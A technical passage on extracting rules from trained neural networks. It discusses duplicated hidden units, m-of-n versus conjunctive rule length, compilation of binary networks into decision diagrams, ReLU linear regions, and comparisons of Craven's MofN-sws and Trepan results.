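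Merging fails when units share a feature but are not copies of each other. Suppose five threshold units take the same five inputs, each with a weight of 1, and have biases of −0.5, −1.5, −2.5, −3.5 and −4.5. The first unit, h1, is on when at least one input is true, h2 when at least two are, and so on up to h5. Together, the units represent a single derived feature, the number of true inputs. An output unit with weights of 1, −1, 1, −1 and 1 on h1 to h5 and a bias of −0.5 is on when that number is odd.

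Here h1 and h2 have identical incoming weights and agree on 27 of the 32 possible inputs. They differ only when exactly one input is true, and merging them would give the wrong answer in those five cases. All five units are necessary, but no single unit's rule involves odd numbers. The local rule for the output is "at least 3 of {h1, not h2, h3, not h4, h5}", which corresponds to ten conjunctive rules. Only three of the ten can ever apply, because h2 is never on without h1, h3 never without h2, and so on.

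Clones are hard to merge for a different reason. Any large enough subset of units can stand in for the layer, even if no two units are alike. One could keep a single clone and discard the other units, but clones differ by small, independent errors that partly cancel when the network uses them all. The reduced network would therefore be a noisier classifier, and rules extracted from it would describe it better than the original network.

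In *Fast Pruning Using Principal Components*, Levin, Leen and Moody work with patterns of activation instead of single units. They use principal component analysis to find the weighted combinations of units that account for most of the variation in a layer, and remove excess parameters on that basis without retraining the network. This suits Weigend's case better, but it leaves combinations of many units, so any rules would describe those combinations instead of single hidden units.

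### Length that comes from the rule language

A rule set can also be enormous when the network is as small as possible. A single threshold unit with 21 inputs, weights of 1 and a bias of −10.5 is on when most of its inputs are true. Although there are no hidden units to multiply the rules and the concept is simply "majority", a conjunctive description needs 352,716 rules. The same concept can be written as a single 11-of-21 rule, which holds when at least 11 of the 21 inputs are true.

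Craven treats this as a separate problem from the growth of local rule sets. He writes that methods restricted to conjunctive rules scale badly to difficult problems, and his examples include both local and global methods. One of the global methods, by Saito and Nakano, produced more than 400 rules for one output, and Towell and Shavlik warned that it might "drown researchers in a sea of rules". Those rules linked inputs directly to the output because Saito and Nakano had no names for the hidden units. Rules about hidden units therefore cannot explain the size of this rule set, or of Thrun's set of 10,000 rules for a robot arm.

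Some of the 400 rules may also have been too general, and therefore false, which would make the count hard to interpret. To test a candidate rule, Saito and Nakano's method turns on the inputs that the rule requires to be true, turns off all the others, and checks that the network predicts the class. It then turns on the inputs that the rule requires to be false and checks that the prediction changes. Suppose the correct rule is "y if x1 and not x2 and not x3 and not x4", but the search allows only two negated literals. The method may then accept "y if x1 and not x2 and not x3", because it never turns on x4.

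### Compiling threshold networks into decision diagrams

If the problem is the rule language, one can look for a language in which the length of a description depends only on what the network computes. Ordered binary decision diagrams come close. They are like decision trees, except that every path tests the inputs in the same order and branches merge when everything after them is the same.

The five-input example, with weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, needs only five tests. The diagram tests x1 first, and if x1 is false, the answer is no. Otherwise it tests x2 and then x3. If both are true, the answer is yes, and if both are false, it is no. If only one is true, the two paths merge into a single test of x5, and the answer is yes if x5 is false. The diagram never tests x4, whose weight is zero.

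A decision diagram for the majority of 21 inputs needs 121 tests. It only has to track how many of the inputs tested so far are true and how many are false. Each count can be anything from 0 to 10 before the answer is settled, which gives 11 × 11 = 121 combinations, each needing one test.

*BDD4BNN* (2021) cites Bryant's proof that these diagrams can serve as a canonical form of logical functions. Each function has exactly one diagram once the order of the inputs is fixed and the diagram contains no unnecessary tests. The network with one hidden unit and the network with ten copies of it therefore have the same diagram, which tests x1 and x2 once each. Because the finished diagram contains no hidden units, there is no need to merge duplicates by hand, and the five units that count true inputs pose no problem either.

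Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, showed how to apply this idea to trained networks with true-or-false inputs and threshold units. They first convert each unit separately into an exactly equivalent small logical circuit. Then they connect the circuits in the same way as the units and compile the result, again exactly, into a sentential decision diagram, a more compact relative of the ordered decision diagram.

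For a single unit with n inputs, the size of an ordered diagram can grow in proportion to 2^(n/2) in the worst case. If the weights and threshold are whole numbers, a better limit is proportional to n × W, where W is the sum of their absolute values. For majority of 21, n × W is 21 × 32 = 672. Multiplying decimal weights by a constant and rounding turns them into whole numbers, but each extra digit of precision makes W about ten times larger.

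Shi and colleagues measured how the precision of the weights affected single units with 256 inputs, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. With one digit of precision, the units were about 97.8% accurate on test images, and with two digits 98.6%. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits all ten attempts to build one ran out of memory. Each diagram described only one unit, and accuracy was already close to its limit at two digits, so the length of an exact description can depend heavily on fine details of the weights that hardly matter to the task.

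The researchers also compiled small convolutional networks for the same 16 × 16 black-and-white images. Two networks with identical layouts, trained from different random starting points to distinguish ones from twos, had accuracies of 98.18% and 96.93%. One diagram had 1,298 nodes and the other had 203. But the networks had learned different functions. On average over all possible images, 11.77 pixels had to change to alter the first network's answer, compared with 3.62 for the second. Asking whether description length follows "the concept" therefore makes sense only if "the concept" means the function a network has learned, which can differ greatly between networks trained for the same task.

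In another network, which distinguished zeros from ones, some pixels near the middle of the image had no effect on the output. They fed only one filter in the second layer, and the compiled circuit showed that the output did not depend on it. A local method would still have produced rules for that filter.

The network for zeros and ones had 98.74% accuracy and a diagram with 5,900 nodes, too many to read from end to end. But Shi and colleagues could use the diagram to find short, exact explanations of single decisions. In one image of a zero, three white pixels guarantee that the network outputs "zero", whatever the other 253 pixels are. This is a conjunctive rule with three literals. It also exposes a weakness, because the network still outputs "zero" when the other pixels are filled in so that the image looks like a one.

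*Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) notes that this technique has handled networks with hundreds of inputs. However, the convolutional networks were trained with sigmoids, which Shi and colleagues replaced with thresholds before compiling. The diagrams are exact for the altered networks, so this approach avoids the problem of duplicated units but still assumes that each unit is either on or off.

### Linear regions in ReLU networks

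For ReLU networks, an exact description usually has to state which linear formula applies where. Each ReLU in the first hidden layer switches on along a straight boundary, and together the boundaries divide the input space into regions with one formula each. With two numerical inputs and one hidden layer of n units, there can be at most

1 + n + n(n − 1)/2

regions. That is 56 regions for 10 units, 211 for 20 and 5,051 for 100.

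Ten copies of one unit share a boundary, so they create no more regions than one copy would. Near-copies have slightly different boundaries, so they do add regions, even if the formulas on either side of a boundary are almost the same. A wide network could therefore have thousands of regions even if it has learned something simple. In 2019, Boris Hanin and David Rolnick found that the number of regions in ReLU networks grows roughly as the number of hidden units raised to the power of the number of inputs, both before and during training. This is far below the theoretical maximum for deep networks.

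A method such as RENTT gives regions their own leaves in a tree, so the tree grows with the number of regions. Rules for a classification can be much shorter, because neighbouring regions often lead to the same class and one rule can cover them. How much shorter depends on the problem. Lal and Mithal's longest exact rule list was about 70 times as long as their shortest, although the networks' hidden layers were the same size.

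### What Craven's comparison measured

Craven compared the two approaches in his chapter on MofN-sws. He trained networks with soft weight-sharing on two problems, word stress (from the NETtalk data set) and promoters, and applied both MofN-sws and Trepan to the same networks. For comparison, he also used C4.5 to learn rules directly from the data. The figures are averages over ten training sets.

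| Problem and method | Fidelity | Rules | Literals | Feature references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word stress, MofN-sws | 91.5% | 17.5 | 661.9 | 661.9 |
| Word stress, Trepan | 92.1% | 15.2 | 337.0 | 71.7 |
| Word stress, C4.5 | – | 233.5 | 466.5 | 466.5 |
| Promoters, MofN-sws | 89.3% | 8.2 | 119.6 | 119.6 |
| Promoters, Trepan | 91.7% | 6.7 | 217.7 | 119.7 |
| Promoters, C4.5 | – | 23.2 | 47.3 | 47.3 |

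Trepan's trees have two different sizes because Craven measured them in two ways. To count literals, he wrote a separate rule for each leaf, so the test at the top of the tree appears in every rule. To count feature references, he counted each test in the tree only once. He considers the literal count biased against Trepan because it includes the same test more than once.

How the methods compare in size depends heavily on the measure. On word stress, the MofN-sws rules are about nine times as long as Trepan's trees in feature references, but only about twice as long in literals. On promoters, the two are practically equal in feature references, and the MofN-sws rules are shorter in literals. The number of rules alone is misleading. On word stress, C4.5 produces 13 times as many rules as MofN-sws, but its rules average two literals each, while the MofN-sws rules average 38.

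Trepan's descriptions were much shorter on the word stress problem, but Craven does not report a significant difference in fidelity there. On the promoter problem, Trepan's fidelity was significantly higher, but its descriptions were no shorter. Trepan was also slightly more accurate on both problems, by 1.8 percentage points on word stress and 0.2 on promoters. These results support Craven's preference for Trepan, but they cover only two problems.

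Craven's word-stress networks gave 16.0 rules with 724.5 literals without soft weight-sharing, and 17.5 rules with 616.1 literals with it. His main comparison lists 661.9 literals for what should be the same quantity as the 616.1. He writes that soft weight-sharing saved 108 literals, which fits 616.1, so the larger figure may be a misprint. With either figure, the MofN-sws rules have between eight and ten times as many feature references as Trepan's trees.

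These results do not test whether rule sets grow with the network. For each training set, Craven tried networks with 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 hidden units, kept the size with the best cross-validation accuracy, and extracted rules only from networks of that size. The comparison shows that a local description can be much longer than a global one of the same network, but not how the length of either changes with network size.

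One could test this directly by training networks of many sizes on a problem with a known answer, such as one of the MONKS problems. Each has only 432 possible cases, so one could keep only the networks that classify every case correctly and therefore compute the same function. If the local rule sets still grew with the number of hidden units, the growth would have to come from the networks rather than the concept. One could then merge duplicate units and measure how much of the growth remained.

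### Rules for each layer of a deep network

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, measured how long a rule has to be to describe a single unit well. Their method chooses a cut point for the unit, and one for each of its inputs, that best separates the relevant cases. It then ranks the inputs by the size of their weights and tries every m-of-n rule that uses the top one, the top two, and so on. This takes about n² candidates for a unit with n inputs, instead of an exponential number. The method chooses the rule with the lowest value of

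error + β × complexity

where β sets how heavily length counts. In one example, a unit that detects a pattern in a small patch of an image, the most accurate rule was a 5-of-13 rule. A moderate penalty replaced it with a 3-of-4 rule, which had about 1.7 times the error. A heavy penalty left a single literal with about five times the error.

The complexity score is the logarithm of the number of literals the rule would have in conjunctive form, divided by the largest value possible for a unit with that many inputs. Because it is based on conjunctive form, the score rates some simple rules as complex. An 11-of-21 rule for a unit with 21 inputs gets the worst possible score, 1, even though "majority" is easy to understand.

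Odense and d'Avila Garcez applied the method to three networks with the same layers, trained to recognise handwritten digits. They took each layer's inputs from the network itself, so mistakes in the rules for one layer could not affect the next. In the hidden layers, they often found no rule that was both short and accurate. The third layer was usually the worst. Many of its inputs seemed too weak individually to include in a rule, but together they changed the result. Wider layers could plausibly need longer rules for this reason, since a rule can leave out less when more inputs contribute to the result.

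In some layers, however, the error stopped falling no matter how complex the rules became, which suggests a limit of m-of-n rules with one cut point per unit. The complexity of the rules also depended on the activation function, not just the number of units. A network with hyperbolic-tangent units allowed much simpler rules than an otherwise identical network with ReLUs, at about the same minimum error.

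The output layer was far easier to describe. Rules that used as few as three of its 128 inputs often matched the network more than 99% of the time. But no rule of any length accurately described the output layer of the third network, whose first three layers had learned without labels. Odense and d'Avila Garcez then examined the output layers of two more networks, one for faces and one for clothing. The table gives their results with β = 0.1. The last column, calculated from the definition of the score, gives the length of the shortest m-of-n rule that would have the average complexity.

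| Images | Inputs to the output layer | Agreement with the network | Complexity score | Shortest rule with that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 128 | 98.7% | 0.06 | about 8 literals |
| Faces | 256 | 99.9% | 0.024 | about 7 literals |
| Clothing | 1,024 | 98.8% | 0.06 | about 60 literals |

The rules for the clothing network are much longer than those for the digit network, but the two networks have the same score because the score is relative to the width of the layer. Width alone does not explain the difference in length, since the face network has twice as many inputs as the digit network but slightly shorter rules. Clothing may be harder to classify than digits, and the clothing network also has larger convolutional layers.
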